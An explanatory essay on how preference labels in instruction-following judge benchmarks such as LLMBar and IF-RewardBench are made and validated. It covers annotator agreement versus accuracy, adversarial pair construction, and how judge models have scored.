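# Inter-annotator agreement and label validity in instruction-following preference benchmarks

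## What does a preference label in an instruction-following benchmark claim?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take an instruction in ordinary language and write a reply. To find out which of two models follows instructions better, researchers can show people a reply from each and ask them to choose, but this is slow and expensive. Since about 2023, they have often had another language model, called a judge, compare the replies instead. Judges also make mistakes, so researchers test them on meta-evaluation benchmarks, which are collections of instructions, each with two replies (an output pair) and a recorded answer about which reply is better.

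In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) present LLMBar, an instruction-following preference benchmark of 419 output pairs with labels decided by people. To support these labels, they report that experts who labelled a sample agreed 94% of the time. What that agreement rate shows about the labels depends on what each label means.

### One item, from annotator to score

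In an invented example, a user asks a model to put the sentence "The committee meets on Tuesdays" into the past tense. Output 1 is "The committee met on Tuesdays." Output 2 is "Every Tuesday, the committee comes together to share ideas and carry its work forward." Output 2 is longer and warmer, but it is in the present tense.

An annotator compares both outputs against the instruction and chooses output 1. The benchmark's creators may ask for another opinion and settle any dispute before they record the answer as the gold label. Everyone who later scores a judge on this item treats that label as true. Zeng et al. write an item as a tuple (I, O₁, O₂, p), where I is the instruction, O₁ and O₂ are the outputs, and p is the number of the better output, in this case 1.

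The judge receives everything except the label p and picks one output. In LLMBar, each judge sees every pair twice, the second time with the outputs in reverse order, because many judges favor one position. A judge that picks the past-tense sentence both times gets full marks on the item, and one that always picks the first output gets half. The judge's accuracy is its average score over all items, and random guessing would give 50%. If a curator had entered 2 instead of 1 by mistake, a judge that picked the right output both times would score zero on this item, and its published accuracy would not show that the label was wrong.

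### Better, or merely preferred

The same value of p, the last element of the tuple, can mean different things in different datasets. For *AlpacaFarm*, a framework for studying how models learn from human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) showed crowdworkers two outputs and asked which one they preferred. A label of 1 in their data records that a person, or most of a small group, liked output 1 more, so another worker can prefer output 2 without contradicting the label. In LLMBar, p = 1 means that output 1 is "objectively better" at following the instruction, where following means parsing an open-ended instruction correctly and adhering to its requirements. This is a claim about the two texts, so it can be false, and two annotators who disagree about it cannot both be right.

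One pair that Zeng and colleagues found in the AlpacaFarm data shows the difference. The instruction was to formulate a single question that requires a yes or no answer. One output was a question about whether the reader had eaten lunch that day, and the other was about whether the reader had attended the meeting. Both comply, but the lunch question was labelled as the preferred output, and Zeng and colleagues discarded the pair. By contrast, in an item they wrote themselves, only one output answers the question, which is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. That output is a single line stating that there was an independence referendum. The other is a long, fluent paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and the independence movement. A reader may well enjoy it more, but it doesn't answer the question because it never mentions the vote.

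Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar because of pairs like the one about lunch. In 2023 researchers mostly tested judges against crowd or volunteer preferences on randomly sampled pairs, and people agreed on these rather poorly. They cite agreement of 66% for AlpacaFarm, measured by how often one further annotator matched the majority of three, and 63% for MT-Bench, including ties. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zeng and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of human preference. They argue that a judge that matches such labels well may only have matched the annotators' tastes, so nobody could rely on it to notice whether an output did what the user asked. Developers who trusted it might end up with models that sound like good assistants but do not carry out the task.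 Zeng and colleagues therefore chose to test judges only on pairs where an objective difference exists.

The diagnosis is partly right. Dubois and colleagues did find that their annotators favoured longer outputs, even after they had screened 34 candidates and kept only the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. But annotators also disagree for reasons other than taste. When a human choice in the MT-Bench study differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of them may have deferred to a confident explanation. Others had presumably overlooked something, which can happen just as easily on a pair with an objective answer, so removing matters of taste from a benchmark would not remove these errors.

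The line between objective and subjective preferences is not always sharp. In another LLMBar item the user writes, "Make up a nickname for me." One output asks for an interesting fact about the user, since most nicknames have to do with a person's life or character. The other offers the nickname "Nickname". The gold label favours the question, on the ground that hardly anyone would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname. That reasoning is sensible, but the favoured output contains no nickname, and LLMBar's rules for judges put first whether an output "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction". A careful reader could defend either answer. "Objective" here has to mean something like "what a reasonable reader would conclude about the user's wishes", which is clear in cases like the Catalan referendum but depends on interpretation in others.

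Some later benchmarks tie the word down further. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, split each instruction into constraints, meaning separately checkable requirements, and record for each output whether it meets each one. Write j = 1 where an output meets a constraint and j = 0 where it does not. Output v then counts as better than output u only if

j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every constraint k, and j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one k.

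The committee instruction requires the past tense and an otherwise unchanged sentence. Output 1 meets both constraints and output 2 meets neither, so the rule yields the same label as before. If one output were instead "The committee met on Thursdays" and the other repeated the original sentence, the first would have the right tense but the wrong day, and the second would have the right day but the wrong tense. Neither would dominate, so the rule would give no label. Under LLMBar's format, a curator would have to edit such a pair, drop it, or decide that tense matters more than the day.

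Even the firmest label only ranks two outputs on one criterion. It doesn't show how large the difference is or whether the preferred output is good, and it can't record a tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a separate set of items for ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. On these items, a good judge must rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

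### Agreement and two kinds of accuracy

When a label can be true or false, it is important to distinguish three quantities that papers all report as percentages, often side by side.

| Quantity | Comparison | When it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | One person's labels with another's | Whenever two people label the same items |
| An annotator's accuracy | A person's labels with the truth | Only where some other route to the truth exists |
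| A judge's accuracy | A model's choices with the gold labels | For every judge that runs the benchmark |

The middle row is the one that would vindicate the gold labels, and it is usually the one nobody can measure. It is tempting to read it off the first row. With only two possible labels, a little algebra shows how far that works. Suppose two annotators agree on a share A of the items. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong; let w be the share of all items on which they agree and are wrong. Their average accuracy is then

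(A − w) + (1 − A)/2 = (1 + A)/2 − w.

If two annotators agree on 90% of items and are never both wrong, their average accuracy is 95%. If they are both wrong on 20% of items, their average accuracy is 75%, even though they still agree on 90%. Comparing their labels shows how often they agree, but not how often they are both wrong.

Wrong gold labels also distort the judge's score. Suppose there are 100 items like the one about the committee, and two annotators who both favor polished prose. On 20 items, this bias leads both of them to choose the wrong output, so the gold labels are wrong. They disagree on 10 items, which the curators settle correctly, and are both right on the remaining 70. A judge that always identifies the better output would score 80%, while a judge that shares the annotators' bias and errs on only those 20 items would score 100%.

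### Reliability and validity

In the study of measurement, this is the older distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, and validity is how well the labels measure what their makers intend them to measure. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability by comparing a mercury thermometer, whose repeated readings vary by 0.1°C, with a less reliable infrared one, whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer would still be more reliable if its scale had been printed two degrees too high, but every reading would be wrong.

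*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, draws on the same theory and divides measurement errors into random and systematic ones. Two independent annotators tend to make random errors on different items, which produces disagreement, whereas a systematic error they share, such as a bias toward polished responses, produces agreement.

The standard reason for reporting agreement, given by Artstein (2017) in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, is that annotators create the labels, so there is no answer key to check them against. Researchers can instead check whether the process is reproducible. If it is not, they have no grounds to expect correct labels from it. But a reproducible process can still produce incorrect labels. As Artstein and Poesio (2008) write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, two observers of an event "may well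 share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong."

A judge can be consistent without being correct. One prompting method in the LLMBar study had GPT-4 reason about both orders of a pair and then reconcile any conflict. On the 100 pairs taken from existing preference data and cleaned up, GPT-4 chose the same output in both orders every time. Its accuracy against the gold labels was 94%, so if the labels are right, it was consistently wrong on six pairs.

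Validity applies to the benchmark as a whole as well as to its individual labels. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term construct validity for whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure, which includes whether its content covers everything important about that phenomenon. LLMBar could lack this coverage even if every label were correct. Zeng and colleagues concede that its items are all single exchanges and could be more diverse, so an evaluator with a high score may not judge long conversations well.

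### What depends on the labels

Wrong labels matter because developers use benchmark scores to choose judges and reward models. A reward model is trained on preference data to assign each output a number, higher for better. According to Malik and colleagues, developers use reward models to pick the best of several candidate outputs, to filter training data, and to provide the signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where training shifts a model towards outputs that score well.

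Annotators' incidental preferences can carry through to much later stages of this process. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, outputs from the starting model averaged 278 characters. When Dubois and colleagues drew sixteen outputs per instruction and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, the average rose to 570, although nobody had asked for longer texts. A meta-evaluation benchmark should expose a reward model that favors length, but a benchmark whose own labels favor length will give it a high score instead. Even clean labels would not guarantee a good choice of reward model, because Malik and colleagues found that the top-scoring one may work poorly in training if it comes from a different model family than the model being trained.

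Errors also spread when one benchmark reuses another's data. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, included all 419 LLMBar pairs in its section of hard chat questions, along with any mistakes in them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, write that benchmark makers normally freeze their labels at release and that others build on them without rechecking. They add that a pair with no clear winner may do no harm as training data, where noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark, the same pair is a defect because its label is treated as correct each time someone ranks a model.

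A single wrong label can sometimes change a ranking. In 2023 the two best ways of prompting GPT-4 on LLMBar averaged 85.4% and 85.2%. The average weights five subsets equally, and the smallest has 46 pairs, so each pair in it counts for about 0.43 points. If the two methods had chosen differently on one of those pairs and its label was wrong, correcting the label could reverse their order. Larger gaps are less vulnerable to labeling errors, but gaps have been shrinking. Wen and colleagues report that judges are close to saturating both LLMBar and RewardBench 2. As the best judges make fewer real mistakes, faulty labels account for a larger share of their remaining losses.

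## How do expert annotators produce the labels?

Whether a label is right depends partly on who chose it and what that person could see. Some benchmark makers have a person compare two whole outputs and pick one. Others have people answer smaller questions, then apply a formula to the answers. Others leave most of the labelling to language models or scripts and have people check the results.

### Curating whole pairs

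Zeng and colleagues curated LLMBar themselves. For the natural subset, 100 pairs drawn from existing preference data, a curator read each instruction, its two outputs and the label that crowdworkers or others had already given. The pair could stay if one output was objectively better and the label agreed. Otherwise, they modified the pair, or discarded it if it was difficult to modify.

The other 319 pairs form the adversarial subset, in which the worse output is meant to look attractive. The curators set up each pair so that they expected one output to be worse, for instance because it was written for a similar but different instruction. They then read the pair to confirm this. Sometimes the output written for the other instruction also answered the original one, so the curators filtered the pair out.

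A curator therefore knew the proposed answer before judging the pair. This makes the work faster, but a curator who expects output 1 to be better may look less hard for its faults. Because the curators already knew the gold labels, Zeng and colleagues measured agreement by giving a sample of finished pairs to two authors who had not curated the benchmark. The 94% agreement comes from this later check, which played no part in choosing the labels.

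LLMBar labels cannot record a tie, so an unsure annotator who cannot edit the outputs has to guess. LLMBar's curators can rewrite an output until it is clear which one is better.

### Labelling one constraint at a time

In IF-RewardBench, a language model first splits each instruction into a checklist of constraints. Annotators then correct the checklist, following guidelines to look for vague or invented constraints, omissions, bad paraphrases, and requirements from earlier in a conversation that no longer apply. For each instruction, Wen and colleagues then have a single model write eight responses, so that differences in style between models do not affect the comparison.

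Two annotators independently read each response alongside the instruction and the checklist. They mark each constraint as followed or not followed and briefly explain why. A response that only partly meets a constraint fails it, and annotators must ignore anything outside the checklist. A third person, the inspector, reviews every case where the two disagree and about a third of the rest. The inspector relabels any discrepancy, and the annotators discuss it until they reach a consensus. By checking some of the cases where the annotators agree, the inspector can catch mistakes they both made.

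Three of the source benchmarks came with scripts for checking their constraints, and Wen and colleagues used those scripts instead of annotators. These benchmarks supplied 218 of the final 842 instructions.

Wen and colleagues then apply their rule that the better response must do at least as well as the other on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose a librarian asks for a notice about Friday's early closing that has at most 15 words, gives the closing time and does not apologise. A model writes four versions, and the annotators mark each constraint in each version 1 if the notice follows it and 0 if not.

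| Notice | At most 15 words | Gives the time | No apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The library closes at 3 p.m. this Friday." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: "Sorry, the library closes at 3 p.m. this Friday." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: "Sorry, the library closes early this Friday." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: "The library closes at 3 p.m. this Friday, so please return or renew your books before then at the front desk." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

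Notice A is better than the other three, and B is better than C. Notice D has no apology but is too long, so the rule gives no preference between D and B. It also gives none between D and C, although D meets two constraints and C only one. Ranking by the number of constraints met would put D above C, but that assumes the closing time and the lack of an apology together matter more than the word limit. The rule therefore labels four of the six pairs.

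Annotators then review each preference the rule produces. They see both responses, the checklist, and the earlier verdicts with their reasons. They remove a preference if both responses broke the same constraint but the losing one broke it less badly. For example, under the rule, a 200-word notice that gives the closing time beats a 16-word notice that omits it, since both exceed the word limit, but many readers would prefer the short one. They also remove pairs that differ greatly in style or writing quality, or in which the losing response is better in those respects. Wen and colleagues kept a preference only if two annotators independently found it correct and unambiguous, and 71.2% passed. Some of the rejected preferences may have been correct, since an annotator could reject a preference just because the two responses differed too much in style.

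Wen and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed on 92% of judgments in the initial labelling, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the later review, which they call cross-validation, agreement was 95% and kappa 0.87. The initial figures measure agreement between two people who worked separately, while the later ones measure annotators' agreement with the final judgments after they had seen the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them. The increase is therefore not necessarily a gain in reliability, because a reviewer can easily accept a plausible reason without working through the response again. The initial figures are the better guide to how consistently people apply the guidelines on their own.

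IF-RewardBench's 92% is also not directly comparable with LLMBar's 94%, because an LLMBar annotator makes one choice for each pair, while an IF-RewardBench annotator makes about five judgments for each response. If two annotators agree on 92% of constraints and their disagreements fall at random, they will differ on at least one constraint in about a third of responses with five constraints (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34).

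The labelling procedure can also change which response is preferred. In LLMBar's nickname item, the gold label marks a question to the user as better than the reply "Nickname". Under the IF-RewardBench guidelines, the question would fail the constraint because it contains no nickname. A strict annotator might pass "Nickname", making it the preferred response, or fail it too, leaving the pair without a preference.

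All this checking is affordable at the scale of a benchmark. Wen and colleagues spent about $15,000 on 9,145 preferences, or roughly $1.64 each.

### Having the same person write the prompt and the criteria

The annotators of LLMBar and IF-RewardBench often have to work out what somebody else wanted. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the same person write each prompt and its rubric, a list of up to 20 criteria for judging replies. The benchmark has 1,645 prompts. For prompts that depend on earlier conversation, the annotator first chats with a model and then writes the final instruction. The researchers keep a prompt only if the model's reply fails to follow it, and other people review the rubric over several rounds.

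One rubric is for a request about hiking trails in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria include recommending five to eight hikes, ordering them from shortest to longest, and putting each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. In the researchers' example, an annotator passed a reply on six criteria and failed it on the headers, which were only bold.

AdvancedIF tests the models that write replies, so it has no gold labels for output pairs. People write the criteria, and a language model, o3-mini, decides whether a reply meets them. On a separate set of replies that people had also labelled, o3-mini's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.723, where 1 would be perfect. A reply gets credit only if it meets every criterion, so a judge that wrongly failed 5% of met criteria at random would reject about 30% of perfect replies to a prompt with seven criteria.

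The writer of a prompt knows its intended meaning, which other readers must infer from the text. Surge AI (2025), the company that supplied the annotators, gives the example of a fitness assistant whose standing instructions make user safety its "#1 priority". A user who tore a knee ligament a few weeks ago asks for an exercise and meal plan to look "ripped" at a wedding in two months. According to Surge AI, the model should write an aggressive plan while allowing for the injury and asking clarifying questions. Another careful reader might want the assistant to wait for the answers before writing the plan. Reviewers can catch an unclear criterion, but when one person writes both the prompt and the rubric, there is no independent rubric for comparison.

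### Letting models vote and people check

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, test whether judges can apply single criteria correctly. Each item has an instruction, one response, one criterion, and a label for whether the response meets it. AdvancedIF supplied the criteria for 2,244 of the 3,486 items. Language models made the labels in three stages:

1. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each check a response against its whole list of criteria. The researchers drop every criterion on which all four agree.
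2. The same models look at each remaining criterion separately and give reasons. If all four now agree, their verdict becomes the label and the item joins the easy subset, which has 2,034 items.
3. For the rest, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read those reasons and give their own verdicts. If the two agree, the item joins the hard subset, which has 1,452 items. If they differ, the researchers discard it.

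Pan and colleagues chose this design after testing it on 506 items with human labels. Two people had labelled 253 cases on which models disagreed. GPT-4.1 then minimally rewrote each response to reverse the answer, and people checked the result. When the four models were unanimous, they matched the human labels 96.6% of the time. When they were split, a majority vote, a common way to settle disputes among annotators, matched 69.5% of the time. The verdict of the two additional models, which weighed the reasons, matched 85.4% of the time.

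To check the finished benchmark, two people independently labelled 160 items and resolved their differences by discussion. Their joint answer matched the models' label on 85.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.702. These figures don't measure how often the two people agreed before the discussion. On the other 24 items, either the people or the models were wrong, or the criterion was open to interpretation. Pan and colleagues conclude that the labels are trustworthy enough to serve as ground truth, but accept that some errors may remain. They also write that the models sometimes judged more objectively than the human annotators. If so, some of the models' labels on those 24 items may be correct.

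o3 helped set every label in the hard subset and was then tested as a judge on the same subset, which may have raised its score. It had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) at 84.8%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 83.0%. DeepSeek-R1 had the same role in the labelling but scored only 73.6%, so taking part does not guarantee a high score. Still, o3's lead of less than two points is weak evidence that it is a better judge than Gemini 3 Pro, because o3 helped set the labels.

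### Checking with a script

Some constraints need no annotator because a short program can check them. IFEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of checkable instruction. One prompt asks for a research proposal on how language changes over time, in at least 250 words, with no commas and no letter "c". A script gives the same verdict every time, so annotator agreement is not an issue. But Surge AI points out that the script would also pass 250 words of nonsense that met those constraints. Surge AI sells human annotation and has an interest in finding fault with scripts, but the criticism is fair. IFBench, a later collection of constraints, has a similar limitation. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the paper that introduced it, concedes that the constraints may sometimes seem "unnatural or contrived".

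Malik and colleagues use automated checks and human review to label the Precise IF part of RewardBench 2. They take a real user's prompt and add a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Small programs called verifier functions check whether each output obeys the constraint, and each of the 160 items pairs one output that passes with three that fail. People then check that obeying the constraint did not make the passing output worse in other ways. They can reject an item, but the verifier function determines which output is correct.

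Scripts also have trouble checking some requirements that sound easy to count. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a request asks for ten titles of no more than eight words each, and a program has to identify the titles in the reply before it can count their words. *VerIF* (2025) found that code was more accurate than language models at checking length and keywords, but less accurate at checking style and content. The test pairs came from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), which used GPT-4o to build all 444 of them, so the result for style may partly reflect agreement between language models.

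### What "expert" means

| Benchmark | Who decides | What they see | If neither output is better | How a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Authors of the paper | Both outputs and a proposed answer | They edit or drop the pair | The curators decide |
| IF-RewardBench | Trained annotators, or a script | One response and a checklist, then both responses | The rule records no preference | An inspector relabels and the group discusses |
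| AdvancedIF | The prompt's writer sets criteria, o3-mini applies them | One reply and its rubric | Does not arise, as replies are scored singly | Reviewers check the rubric |
| RubricEval | Four models, then two more | One response and its criteria, then the other models' reasons | Does not arise, as responses are scored singly | The item is dropped if the last two models differ |
| Precise IF | A verifier function | The output's text | Does not arise, as only one output passes | No dispute, but people can reject the item |

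The word "expert" covers very different people. In LLMBar, the experts are paper authors, who know exactly what the benchmark counts as following an instruction. Wen and colleagues write in their introduction that "multiple human experts" labelled each example, and later describe the annotators as college students. These 22 annotators held or were studying for degrees: eleven in computer science, six in literature, two in economics, and one each in mathematics, chemistry and civil engineering. All had passed an exam and completed a tutorial. Surge AI also credits "human experts" with the prompts and rubrics of AdvancedIF, but does not describe their qualifications. Pan and colleagues call the people who checked RubricEval simply "annotators".

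In instruction-following preference benchmarks, an expert is mostly someone who has learned the labelling rules and applies them with care. Other kinds of evaluation rely on professionals. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, call expert-written rubrics the gold standard and mention datasets that took hundreds of physicians or bankers to produce. Checking whether a notice contains an apology requires no professional training, and Wen and colleagues removed instructions that called for highly specialised knowledge. Annotators who have learned the same rules will tend to agree, but whether they are also more accurate depends on the rules.

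### Does expertise improve the labels?

Zeng and colleagues labeled their own benchmark, LLMBar, with 94% agreement, compared with 66% among AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. This gap can't be attributed to the annotators alone, because Zeng and colleagues also removed or rewrote pairs with no objective difference, which would have raised agreement among crowdworkers too.

Agreement can vary widely with the choice of items, even among annotators with similar credentials. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators from a professional company, all with a bachelor's degree and at least two years' experience, worked on six tasks. On the task with the highest agreement, at least four annotators chose the same label for 89.9% of items. On the task with the lowest agreement, which had by far the longest guidelines and texts, the figure was 44.8%.

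Studies in which experts and other people label the same material are more informative, though most concern other tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared one expert with crowdworkers on hate speech in German TikTok data. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Average kappa was 0.65 between the expert and individual workers, but 0.47 between the workers themselves. This would be expected if the workers were making much the same judgment as the expert, but less consistently. In that case, a majority vote among several ordinary annotators can largely substitute for an expert's labels.

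Crowdworkers did much worse in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), where the median weighted kappa between crowd and expert ratings was only 0.33, even with partial credit for near misses. The researchers suggest that the workers had no training in the relevant theory and may have relied on simpler emotional impressions. If many workers take the same shortcut, a majority vote will preserve the mistake. The adversarial pairs in LLMBar encourage a similar shortcut, since the worse output often has the more engaging tone. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), a review of annotation in education research, likewise warns that high agreement can hide superficial judgments when annotators share a bias or don't know the subject.

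There is less evidence about instruction following itself. *InFoBench* (2024) breaks instructions into separate requirements, much as IF-RewardBench does, and compares ways of labelling them. GPT-4 did better overall than workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *InFoBench* considers GPT-4 a workable substitute for experts. This suggests that crowd labels are a poor choice for this work, but it doesn't show how much an expert adds over a careful, trained student.

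Good labels can also come without an agreement figure. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares labels for opinions about particular features of a product or service. The expert's labels had the highest quality, but the researchers could not calculate agreement for that dataset because there was only one expert.

The missing comparison for LLMBar would cost little to run. Crowdworkers could label the same 80 pairs that the authors labelled for the agreement check. If the crowdworkers also agreed about 94% of the time, the high agreement would be mostly due to the selection of clear pairs. If they agreed much less often, the authors' expertise would matter more, but it would still be unclear whether the authors agreed because they read more carefully or because they shared one view of what counts as following an instruction.

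## What do natural and adversarial test pairs each measure?

How readily people agree about an output pair depends partly on how the pair was created. A judge's accuracy can depend on this too. In 2023, ChatGPT with a simple prompt chose the better output in 79% of LLMBar's 100 natural pairs but averaged 32% on its 319 adversarial pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

### How natural is the natural subset?

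Zeng and colleagues drew the natural pairs at random from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², a collection that combines 15 earlier preference datasets. In many pairs, neither output was better. In one LLMEval² entry, a user asks for help hacking into Tina's Facebook. One output is "No, I cannot hack into Tina's Facebook for you" and the other is "No, I cannot hack into Tina's Facebook account". The dataset labels the second as better. Zeng and colleagues discarded the pair.

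The curators rewrote other pairs heavily. One AlpacaFarm instruction was to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." The outputs were "The trees were not covered with snow" and "The snow was covered with trees", and the label marked the second as better. The curators changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, which neither output provided, and then replaced the preferred output with "Covered with snow were the trees", keeping only the original sentence, the losing output and the label.

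Zeng and colleagues write that the natural subset reflects how judges perform in a real-world distribution. They also point out that, despite its name, it offers objective preferences that earlier datasets lacked. It can't fully do both, because a developer who compares two models on everyday requests will get many pairs with no clear winner, like the one about Facebook, and the judge will still have to choose. A score of 96% on the natural subset therefore estimates accuracy on everyday pairs that have a clear winner, some of them only after editing. "Natural" best describes how the worse output usually went wrong, through a model's own mistake rather than by design.

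### Four ways to plant a failure

For the adversarial subset, the curators took instructions from three datasets used to train chatbots (Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT) and used one of four methods to find or write a bad output for each instruction. The accuracies below were measured in 2023 with a simple prompt.

| Part of LLMBar | Pairs | Source of the worse output | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
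| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data, often edited | 93.5% | 79.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | The answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset | 64.2% | 17.9% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 | 76.6% | 29.3% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to be subtly unhelpful | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| Manual | 46 | The curators | 75.0% | 37.0% |

Neighbor, the largest group, relies on a search. For an instruction I from a dataset D, the curators look for the instruction I′ given by

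I′ = arg max sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε.

Here sim is cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two instructions' meanings, and ε is a threshold. Suppose ε is 0.90 and the three instructions closest to I have similarities of 0.96, 0.88 and 0.71. The first is probably a paraphrase of I, so a good answer to it would also be a good answer to I. The search excludes it because its similarity is above the threshold, and returns the second.

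A fairly weak model, LLaMA-7B, then answers I. The competing output is the dataset's existing answer to I′, which came from a stronger model or a person. It is usually better written, but it answers a different question. For the instruction "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4", the search found "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" The better output is "96", and the worse one is a paragraph that explains the general formula, 6s².

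GPTInst works the same way, except that GPT-4 generates the second instruction. GPT-4 tended to swap one phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied. For example, it changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry", and the worse output explains the wrong idiom.

For GPTOut, the curators asked GPT-4 for an answer that looked right but was unhelpful. It usually produced either a correct answer or an obviously bad one, so this group is small. Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage in judging text it wrote. The scores are inconclusive, because GPTOut tied for GPT-4's best adversarial group with the simple prompt but was its worst, at 72.3%, with the prompt that worked best overall.

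The Catalan referendum pair is one of the Manual pairs. In another, a student wants a detailed plan for a national science competition. The worse output is a polished plan for a time machine, and the better one is a plainer plan for an alternative to plastic water bottles.

### What adversarial filtering does to the scores

The curators had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight votes, and dropped the pair if most votes matched the intended label. They then checked and edited the remaining pairs by hand.

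A candidate therefore survived only if at most four of the eight votes were for the intended output. Together, the four judges had matched the intended labels at most half the time on the surviving candidates, however well they did on the full set. Editing later changed some pairs, but ChatGPT's low score on the finished subset results largely from this selection.

The effect can be large. Suppose one judge is always right on 900 of 1,000 candidate pairs and always wrong on the other 100. A filter that keeps only the pairs this judge gets wrong will keep those 100, on which the judge scores 0%. A second judge also gets 900 of the 1,000 right, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, so it scores about 90% on the same 100 pairs. The first judge looks far worse after filtering, although both are equally accurate on the original candidates, so the filtered scores can't be read as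 error rates on ordinary pairs.

Real models share many of their mistakes. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was not used in the filtering but averaged 32.6% on the adversarial groups, almost the same as ChatGPT, while Google's PaLM 2 averaged 60.7%. ChatGPT's low score may therefore be due partly to the filtering and partly to a weakness common to models of its time, which a polished answer could easily mislead. Separating the two causes would require scoring ChatGPT on the candidates before filtering.

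Filtering also raises the share of wrong labels, because it keeps pairs where the judge disagrees with the label, and a judge that is right about a mislabelled pair will disagree. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs are mislabelled and the judge identifies the better output 80% of the time. The filter keeps 40 of the 50 mislabelled pairs and 190 of the other 950, so the share with wrong labels rises from 5% to about 17%, and the hand check then has to catch these errors.

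The cube pair shows that this risk is real. LLaMA-7B's answer was originally 144, which is wrong, and the curators corrected it to 96 only after the votes. ChatGPT was therefore choosing between a wrong number and a correct formula, and preferring the formula was reasonable. Those votes don't show that the corrected pair would mislead ChatGPT.

### How judges have scored since 2023

The best GPT-4 judge of 2023 scored 96.0% on the natural subset and 82.8% on the adversarial one. The adversarial score is the unweighted average of the four groups. Weighting them by number of pairs would raise it to 84.5%.

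*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models on both subsets with one of the LLMBar study's simpler prompts. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models with and without a reference answer written by GPT-4o.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
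| GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the 2023 ChatGPT judge | 82.5% | 36.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 84.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| o1-mini | 92.5% | 88.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0% | 83.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Nemotron-4 340B, a reward model | 95.0% | 84.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| 11 open models, average | 83.1% | 61.7% | Shi and colleagues |
| The same 11 with GPT-4o's answer and a new prompt | 86.8% | 74.9% | Shi and colleagues |

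The last two rows suggest why weaker judges fail. Giving the judge a model answer and instructions for using it added under 4 points on the natural subset but 13 on the adversarial one. A judge that can see what a correct answer looks like is presumably less likely to accept a fluent answer to a different question. Stronger judges gain less. GPT-4.1's score on the adversarial subset rose from 85.3% to 88.6% when it was given a model answer that people had corrected.

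Small judges still have trouble with the four adversarial groups. Using *VERA* (2026), a method for repeatedly updating a trained judge, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0% on these groups and a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 70.2%.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tests the newest large models but gives each only a single score over all 419 pairs. With reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 89.6%. GPT-5.6 scored 87.8% without reasoning, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 74.2%. If Opus 5.5 scored between 95% and 100% on the natural pairs, it must have scored between about 88.7% and 90.3% on the adversarial ones.

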